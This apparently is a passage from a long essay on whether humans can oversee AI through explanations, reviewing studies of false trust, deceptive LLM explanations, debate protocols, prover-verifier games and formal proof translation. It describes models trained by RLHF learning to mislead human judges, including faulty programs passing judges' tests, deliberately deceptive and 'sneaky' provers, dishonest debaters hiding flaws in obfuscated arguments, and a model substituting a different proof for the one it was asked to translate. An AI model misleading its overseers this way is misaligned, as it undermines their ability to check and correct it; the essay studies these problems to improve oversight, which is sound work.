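But participants knew what a wall was before they encountered the AI, and they had practised on mazes with immediate feedback. The code reviewer learned from the AI what counts as an error. Paying her more would make her check the code more carefully, but she would still miss errors she had learned to ignore.

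### When people have no means to check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how explanations affect people who cannot work out the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard entrance exam for engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

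Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answers. A second also saw the *reasoning trace*, the text the model writes before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial products show. For the other two groups, a second model wrote an explanation afterwards, either defending the answer or giving arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Correct judgements overall |
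|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Later defence of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. The study nevertheless concludes that both traces and later defences lead people to accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Its figures support that conclusion only weakly for later defences, and not for traces.

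People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer, about 7 percentage points less often than with no explanation. But each percentage for right or wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is also about 7 points, and the advantage could easily be due to chance.

It is more certain that no group did well. The best groups judged about 60% of answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%. When participants said they did not know how to solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with no explanation and 58.9% with a trace, the best result of any group. Explanations may have helped these participants a little.

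By Bayes' rule, this result means that someone who starts with even odds and accepts an answer after reading a trace should be about 58% confident in it. That is much closer to the 51% justified by the invented explainer optimised to convince people than to the 82% justified by the invented ordinary one.

Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. They were more accurate when they found it unhelpful, accepting 35.6% and judging 66.7% correctly. They found the later defences helpful most often, 83% of the time, even though a different model had written them without access to how the first one reached its answer.

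### False explanations that hold together

The wrong answers in that study were a model's ordinary mistakes, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, deliberately had a model defend false verdicts. Each of 589 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. After each rating, an AI labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Some saw only this verdict, and others also saw a reason for it. The language model GPT-3 wrote the reasons by completing the phrase "This is true because" or "This is false because", so the researchers could get an argument for either verdict on any headline.

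A false verdict persuaded people even without an explanation. It raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 points.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They did not preregister this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison with verdicts given without explanations is better evidence that the explanations themselves misled people.

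Faulty logic made some of the AI's misleading explanations less persuasive, apparently because people noticed the flaws. The researchers broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion and classed it as logically invalid if the conclusion did not follow. When the AI defended a false headline, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. When the AI attacked a true headline, invalid explanations were not significantly less persuasive than valid ones.

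The researchers suggest teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This might help against careless deception, but a valid argument can still start from a false premise. The reviewer's exception, for example, follows logically from the false premise that the library always reads text in the same way.

People who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. They rated their own knowledge, so this may reflect overconfidence rather than a weakness in experts. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference.

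GPT-3 is an old model, and the researchers selected its best explanations by hand and with a filter, so the experiment does not measure how often a current system would mislead people unprompted. It does show that AI did not need to be very capable to mislead people with reasons.

### The first sandwiching experiment, reconsidered

The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues had seemed more encouraging. Participants who could chat with an unreliable language model did better than both the model alone and people without it, on exam questions and on questions about a story they had no time to read in full. The researchers thought participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information. Fok and Weld counted the experiment among their five successes for explanations that people can verify.

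In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, so questioning the model more did not seem to help them catch its errors. They did best when they did not talk to the model at all. The same pattern appeared in data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

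Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can score higher than either the participant or the model alone, even if the participant never judges the model's explanations. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, getting 55 right on her own. The model gets 65 right, and is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she gets 79 right.

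Suppose the questions become much harder, so that she knows only 5 of the 100, while the model still gets 65 right. With the same strategy, she agrees with the model on the other 95, which are the questions where she most needed to oversee it. She gets about 67 right, so her advantage over the model has almost disappeared.

The reanalysis does not prove that participants did this. Harder questions may have led both to longer conversations and to more mistakes, in which case cross-examination could have helped without showing up in the averages. The reanalysis also does not change the result on the stories, where longer conversations were neither better nor worse. Few people could have known the answers there without reading, so questioning the model may have helped some participants. But the improvement on the exam questions no longer shows that people can judge explanations in subjects they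 do not know.

Copying the model may still be sensible. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 99.999% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time. They argue that the person relies on the AI appropriately if she accepts its answer, even when it is wrong, because one should judge a strategy by what a person could know at the time. This seems right for someone who wants good answers. But if an overseer accepts every answer because the system is usually right, her approval adds no information about any particular answer.

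### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Bowman and colleagues' participants may have needed more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues gave both to 106 British freelancers, who worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then read a long answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually, but not always, correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

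GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants ended up right on about 74%, which they could have matched in a few seconds per question by accepting every answer. Half of them also received six suggestions for further research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer, but they did no better, at about 73%. Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong. On average, only 39% of the suggestions seemed likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, though each set contained at least one that did.

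Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research. Their confidence in its right answers rose more, so the research had some value.

Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no contradiction justifies a little more confidence in an answer, provided the search could have found one. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of the AI's answer, and that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, through misunderstandings, for 10% of right ones. If she finds none, her confidence should rise to about 79%. If she finds one, it should fall to 50%. Averaged over both outcomes, her confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 71%.

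Someone who weighs evidence correctly can become surer of a particular wrong answer through bad luck, but her average confidence across many wrong answers should not rise. People's average confidence did rise, which suggests that they gave too much weight to an unsuccessful search, or took anything that agreed with part of the AI's answer as support for the whole. Recchia and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, which means looking for and favouring information that fits what one already believes. With only twelve wrong answers, however, a few misleading questions could have had a large effect.

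These results complicate the cost-benefit account. The freelancers had 20 minutes set aside for checking and did check, but they still missed the errors because they lacked the background to recognize a contradiction. Saving effort therefore doesn't explain why they missed them, and rewarding more effort might have produced more searching of the same kind.

In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues had tried a method similar to Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against. The model, GPT-3.5, answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who chatted with it freely got 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%. Reading both arguments may have helped, but people still did not score higher than the model. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the answer an adviser chooses. They knew of no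 published test in which a method had beaten that baseline with human judges and a leading model as the adviser.

### More help on answers the AI had right

Overseers could concentrate on cases where the AI is unsure, and an explanation might give them a useful starting point there. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions on general knowledge, long documents, specialist science and detecting deception. More than 420 people recruited online supplied the human answers, and GPT-5-mini supplied the AI's.

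The AI answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and the majority answer among the people who tried each question was correct 49.9% of the time. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even someone who always knew which to believe could have improved on the AI's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points.

The researchers then took the questions the AI was least confident about and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On 122 test questions of this kind, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but their 5.3-point improvement on questions it had answered wrongly was not statistically significant.

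Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. The evidence for that is mixed, because if the AI had simply misled people, they should have done worse than before on the questions it got wrong, and they did not. The result does show that people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions, with no clear improvement in overruling wrong ones. In individual responses, the researchers found that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, people tended to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut.

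The helpful suggestions often made checking easier, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict. A suggestion could reduce a long document to one hypothesis that the person could look up, or it could be nearly right and easy to correct. An organisation that measured only total accuracy would see a ten-point improvement and might conclude that its reviewers had become better at oversight, although they had not clearly become better at catching the AI's mistakes.

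### Explanations that helped

Experts with something reliable to check against have done better. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced competitive trivia players teamed up with 16 AI systems in two tournaments. For part of each match, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer.

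The teams did better with AI than either the people or the AI did alone. They replaced a correct answer with a wrong suggestion at only 1.7% of opportunities and failed to take up a correct suggestion at 3.9%. With practice, their rate of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the course of the matches. When an explanation cited specific clues in the question, people were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

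One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI set out the right method, made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and explained it clearly. The wrong answer had the higher confidence score, but a person who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can see that the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen. More generally, when people and AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence predicted who was right hardly better than chance.

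These experts also misjudged some explanations. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team did not adopt a correct suggestion in 64.5% of cases. Gor and colleagues found that coherent explanations that showed an understanding of the question were the most likely to accompany correct answers, but people responded more to quotations and to a surface resemblance to the question. Quoting a clue is useful because the reader can check it, but the quotation could mislead a reader who trusts it without checking.

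Outside evidence can serve the same purpose as the clues did here. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people without special training to assess an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only a certainty score. People in all three groups named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong.

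People who had an explanation opened the documents less often, but they went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. People who trusted the AI less relied more on the documents and less on its explanations. Warren and colleagues placed the evidence next to the verdict because an earlier study had found that people rarely follow links.

In that study, by Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and others in 2025, participants opened a link 22% to 28% of the time, yet overreliance was still lower when sources were listed. The researchers had chosen reliable sources, so participants may have reacted to the sources' names rather than to what the pages said. An AI might have gained the same trust by listing respectable sources that did not support its answer.

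The 2025 study also found that explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, but that inconsistencies in the AI's text made them rely less on wrong ones. This fits Danry and colleagues' result on invalid arguments. People can notice that a text contradicts itself even if they know nothing about the subject. But consistency is a fairly weak test, since a false account can also be consistent.

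### Whether errors leave a trace

In the favourable cases, wrong answers tended to contain errors that people could recognise from what they already knew. They knew before the experiment that a route cannot cross a wall and that 7 lies midway between 5 and 9. The freelancers with legal questions had no such knowledge to check against. They could find statutes and articles online but could not easily tell which exception applied, so the flaw in the AI's answer did not look like a flaw to them.

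On this view, Fok and Weld are largely right about when explanations help, but whether an explanation can be verified depends partly on who is reading it. A lawyer might have spotted in a minute what the freelancers missed in 20. Vasconcelos and colleagues are also right that people check more when checking is easier, provided that a wrong answer can fail the check. Even if both accounts are right, an AI's errors may not remain visible.

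In the maze studies, the researchers made every wrong route pass through a wall. Rewarding an AI for persuasive answers could teach it to hide its errors, and a 2024 experiment suggests that ordinary training can have this effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard method that rewards answers people approve of, without asking the models to deceive anyone. After training, people approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long passages and 18.3% for programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed every test written by the people judging them.

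Training had made the models less like the ordinary explainer in the earlier example and more like the one optimised to convince. The reviewer's own tests would be least reliable against such a system, because she would tend to test for the flaws she had already thought of.

More recent systems are also better at persuasion in general. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The experts in the study competed against the AI, so the result does not show how well an expert audience would resist it. A persuasive system is not necessarily dishonest, since a good teacher has to persuade too. But a system's arguments are weaker evidence the more easily it can argue for either side.

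The reviewer can use some of what worked in these experiments. If the AI's explanation of the exception linked to the library's documentation, she could look there for the sentence that guarantees a shared reading. If she found instead that the reading depends on the settings, that would contradict the explanation. If the documentation didn't mention settings, she would be in the same position as the freelancers, having searched honestly and found no contradiction, and she should be only slightly more confident than before.

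## Can checking part of an explanation be enough?

The reviewer checked a small part of what the AI had told her when she searched the documentation for one sentence about the shared library. Whether such a check can justify accepting the rest depends on how she picks the part.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. If one is false, a reader who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If she was 50% confident that the argument was sound and her checks find nothing wrong, her confidence should rise only to 50.5%. Random checks work better when a bad argument contains many errors. With 100 false steps, 20 checks would find at least one of them 88% of the time.

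A reader needs to check only one step if an opponent who knows where the false step is points to it. She also learns something if the opponent fails. Suppose she is 50% confident that an explanation has no false steps, and the opponent would find a false step 90% of the time if there were one. If the step the opponent attacks turns out to be true, her confidence should rise to 91%, although she has checked only that step.

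### An opponent who looks for the flaw

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to be such opponents. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each AI is rewarded only for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

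In a debate about the 1,000-step argument, the AI defending it would state what holds after step 500. If the conclusion is false, either this midpoint claim is false or the error comes later. The opponent says which half contains the error, the defender gives a midpoint claim for that half, and they repeat this process. After ten halvings only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. If one AI claimed 78,500 and another disputed it, the first would have to give a count for each half of the range. If the two counts added up to 78,500, at least one would be wrong. After about 20 halvings, the AIs would be disagreeing about whether a single number is prime. The judge would only have to add, subtract and test that number.

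She would then have grounds to accept or reject the count, but she would be no better at counting primes. Irving and colleagues say that the reason for an answer may be the whole tree of possible arguments and replies, which is too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree. That path is evidence about the others because each side had every incentive to choose the path most damaging to its opponent. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game can guess which is stronger without being able to evaluate their moves.

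In theory, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. A debate between perfect debaters would let the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class and includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and people are not algorithms.

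Some researchers want debate to help people understand an answer as well as giving them grounds to accept it. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman hopes that whenever people rely on an answer, someone will end the process fully understanding why it is correct. Following a single path through a debate could give the judge this understanding if the dispute really depended on one point, but not if the answer depended on a thousand points and the judge saw only one.

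The reviewer's problem may depend on one point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one AI writing a large change to a program while another looks for faults. The critic says that a library function does not behave as the first AI claimed. The first AI cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up which version is running without understanding the rest of the change. If a critic told the reviewer which setting makes the library read text differently, she could run the library both ways and see that the exception was false. She would also have learned something she could use on other code.

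But the critic has to know about the setting. If both AIs come from the same model and share its blind spot, the debate won't reveal the exception.

### What judges gain from a debate

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that in the first tests of debate on reading comprehension, which used debates of one or two turns about short stories, the arguments did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. That study held longer debates between people, who could quote from the story and answer the judge's questions, and found that accuracy did improve. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives three proposed reasons for the difference: the debates lasted until the judge was ready to decide, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not read the story at all, so the debaters had more to contribute.

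Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who could not read the story answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Language models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, as the proposal requires.

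In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with models as judges. Debate always did better than *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. It also did better than a judge answering alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed on tasks without such a text.

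The text helps the judge because neither debater can change it. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, chosen by two debaters. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels, but they could not lie about a pixel's colour. A judge deciding whether a legal exception applies has no equally firm evidence.

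A judge might also score well because they already knew the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore recorded what judges believed before each debate. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. Judges who were less confident beforehand improved more, and those who were highly confident afterwards were more often right.

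The study also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported *p*-value is 1.0, so the data give no statistical support for this claim. A real carryover would be important because it would suggest that judges had learned something they could apply elsewhere.

According to its title, the weaker AI models used as judges did not correct their judgements. This is a problem for training, because people cannot judge millions of debates and would have to delegate most of them to a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a different task, in which a weak judge reads a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, then decides how much reward the answer deserves. Both findings can be true, because a judge might do this task better with a critic's help and still be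 slow to abandon its first opinion.

The same paper summarises results from the four games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given gap in ability. It succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In the 1,000-step example, the opponent knew where the false step was. If it knew only that the conclusion was false, it would have to guess at each halving which half contained the error. Its chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, so the judge would almost certainly end up looking at a true step.

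Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020, after holding debates between people about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. The debater with the wrong answer could often build a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that the argument must be wrong somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart.

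Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Someone multiplies two secret primes, each several hundred digits long. A quick test can show that the product is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest AI claims that the product is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both AIs know from the quick test that this is false, but neither can say which range contains a factor.

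A judge who knows that factoring is hard might become suspicious of this argument. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments. Honest arguments were also often long and complicated, and one error could ruin them too.

One remedy is to stop following a single path through an argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, even though the judge could read very little of it. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

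### Putting a probability on each part

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps the single path but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, only says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on the chosen part until a small claim is left, which a person judges. The prover earns points if the estimator's numbers are wrong in the direction it named, and more points the larger the error.

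Suppose the prover hides one false part among four, and neither AI can tell which it is. The estimator gives each part a 25% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again among four smaller parts, the next estimate is off by about 6 points, and after five rounds by about a tenth of a point. Hiding the flaw therefore gains the prover almost nothing. The estimator has also rated the original claim as improbable, and the prover cannot show that this rating is wrong.

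Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this, on average over many questions, with not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only under two further assumptions.

The first is that the prover can correctly answer every smaller question its argument raises. An AI that recognises the right answer from experience but cannot justify the steps would not qualify.

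The second is *stability*: small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose 200 of 300 studies say that a drug works. Fifty of the 200 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so a few doubtful studies hardly matter. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In the drug example, ρ is 4.

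The guarantee is much weaker for a proof in which every step is essential. If the prover splits the proof in two at each round, ρ is 2 for every split. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. With 1,000 steps and ten rounds, this is 1/2,048. The computation needed to detect a payoff grows with the square of its reciprocal, which here is over four million. Writing out the proof and checking every step would take less computation.

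The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and they think people should distrust an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements anyway. This seems reasonable for drug trials, but it would rule out much of mathematics and some security reasoning, where one overlooked setting can undo everything else.

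The theorem also assumes that the person judges the last small claim correctly. If the reviewer's last question were whether a shared library makes two components safe, she would answer with the rule the AI taught her. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was itself wrong because of a mistake in its definition of stability, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

### Training answers to be easy to check

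The debate proposals add an opponent to an argument that may be hard to follow. Developers could instead train an AI to write arguments that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

They trained three models in turn. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. With each new round, the verifier learned from incorrect solutions that were harder to detect.

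During training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking the helpful prover's solutions under time pressure also became more accurate, although nobody had trained the models on their judgements. By contrast, training a model only to reach correct answers could make its solutions harder for people to check.

The method had drawbacks. The helpful prover did not become as accurate as a model trained only for correct answers. The training made the helpful prover's solutions clearer, but it also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, who became worse at judging its solutions. Those solutions look convincing for the same reason as those of models trained on human approval. The training also needed problems with known answers, to distinguish the provers' correct solutions from their incorrect ones.

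Someone reading a legible solution can follow more of it and may well learn some mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues measured whether people could judge a solution, which mostly concerns grounds for accepting it. Legibility would help the reviewer if it revealed the assumption about the library's settings. If the verifier had no information about settings, training with it would not encourage the prover to mention them.

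### Criticising the criticism

If an answer is too hard to judge, a criticism of it may be easier to judge, because the critic has already picked out the steps that matter. A criticism of that criticism may be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions.

One group of participants answered a question. A second group critiqued two answers by comparing them, then gave their own. A third group did the same with two critiques, and a fourth with two critiques of critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% in the first group to 82.5% in the second, 90.6% in the third and 93.8% in the fourth.

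Much of the gain came from using more people. A critique of critiques draws on the work of five participants, and a simple vote among five first answers was right 81.8% of the time. The critiques did better than such a vote by almost 9 points on mathematics, but by only about 2 points, or one or two questions out of 64, on two sets of civil-service questions.

The test more relevant to oversight had people judge the work of two AI models on questions that were too hard for most of the participants. One model had about 7 billion parameters and the other had 72 billion.

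| Who gave the answer | Mathematics, smaller model | Mathematics, larger model | English, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| The AI alone | 46.1% | 63.3% | 52.3% |
| A person comparing two AI answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| A person comparing two AI critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% |
| A person comparing two critiques of critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% |

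People did better than they would have by accepting the AI's first answer, the baseline that Recchia and colleagues recommend. This is encouraging, although neither model was among the most capable even in 2025. Reading a third level of criticism did not help, and the number of correct answers fell by one, three and two. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they don't support the hope that oversight keeps getting easier with every level.

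At each level, people also moved further from the question and depended more on what the AI had discussed. If none of its critiques mentions settings, a critique of those critiques is unlikely to mention them either. A person at the top level may therefore choose the right answer more often without knowing more about the subject.

### Predicting new cases

An explanation that conveys knowledge should let its readers predict things they have not been told. Researchers can therefore score an explanation by how well its readers predict what the AI will say about new cases, much as Kim and colleagues proposed testing learners. A reader needs to test only a few predictions, but each test gives evidence about the whole explanation.

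*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the same model to say that penguins can fly. If it says they cannot, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The paper found that language models' explanations often led readers to wrong predictions, and that plausible explanations did no better than implausible ones.

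The score depends on what the reader has to predict. Suppose 100 pieces of code fall under the reviewer's exception, and two of them are dangerous because of unusual settings. If she has to predict the AI's verdicts, she will score 100%, because she and the AI apply the same false rule. That score correctly shows that the explanation was faithful. If she has to predict the verdicts of specialists who never saw the rule, she will score 98%.

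Even the specialists' verdicts may not expose the error if the test is short. A random sample of 20 of the 100 pieces has a 64% chance of including neither dangerous piece. An opponent could help too, by choosing cases where it expects the rule to fail.

Prediction comes closest of these methods to measuring whether a person knows more, because a reader who can predict new cases correctly without looking at the explanation has retained something from it. But she may still be wrong about what she cannot observe, as with the fake diamond.

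### A proof that nobody understands

In mathematics, more than in any other field, people can have good grounds to accept a claim without understanding it. Every step in a *formal proof* is so basic that a computer can check it. Lean is the best-known programming language for writing such proofs. If the checking program works properly, nobody has to read the proof or trust its author.

People had to write formal proofs by hand until AI systems learned to translate ordinary mathematics into them, a process called *autoformalisation*. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that a group of its AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in some 13 million lines of code. By November, it had cut the time to 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose proof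 covers tens of thousands of pages and which no human had fully understood. The company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable.

Someone who wants to rely on the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs to read only a few of its 13 million lines and can leave the rest to the computer. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. She has to check that the formal statement means this, that its definitions mean what they appear to mean, and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

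But no computer can do her part of the job, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement will also pass. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short and uses only school mathematics. A statement about finite simple groups or the motion of fluids relies on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning. A paper from Meta in May 2026 claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that it was full of errors.

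### The argument on the page and the argument in the code

Even when the formal statement is right, a formal proof may not support the explanation that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It published a written proof and a formal one in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two proofs and found that they did not match.

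They show how this can happen with a small example. The expression *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this claim, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. A student who saw only that the translation had passed might conclude that the false factoring was correct.

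The usual procedure encourages this. The AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it, but Lean doesn't check whether the reasoning matches the original. If the original argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

In the Navier–Stokes proof, one written estimate controls a function using four more of its derivatives than the result requires, but the corresponding Lean estimates use five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the formal proof supports the theorem but gives no assurance about the written argument, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

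Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This task is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no program can solve in all cases. The proof concerns the worst case, so people can still compare one paper with one piece of code, but the researchers found that comparison delicate and very time-consuming.

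This is awkward for someone trying to learn from an AI, because nobody has verified the argument she reads, from which she might learn why the theorem is true. The computer has checked a different, enormously long argument that she will never read.

### Reading 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at the time of release at about a third. For the remaining results, readers have only the written argument.

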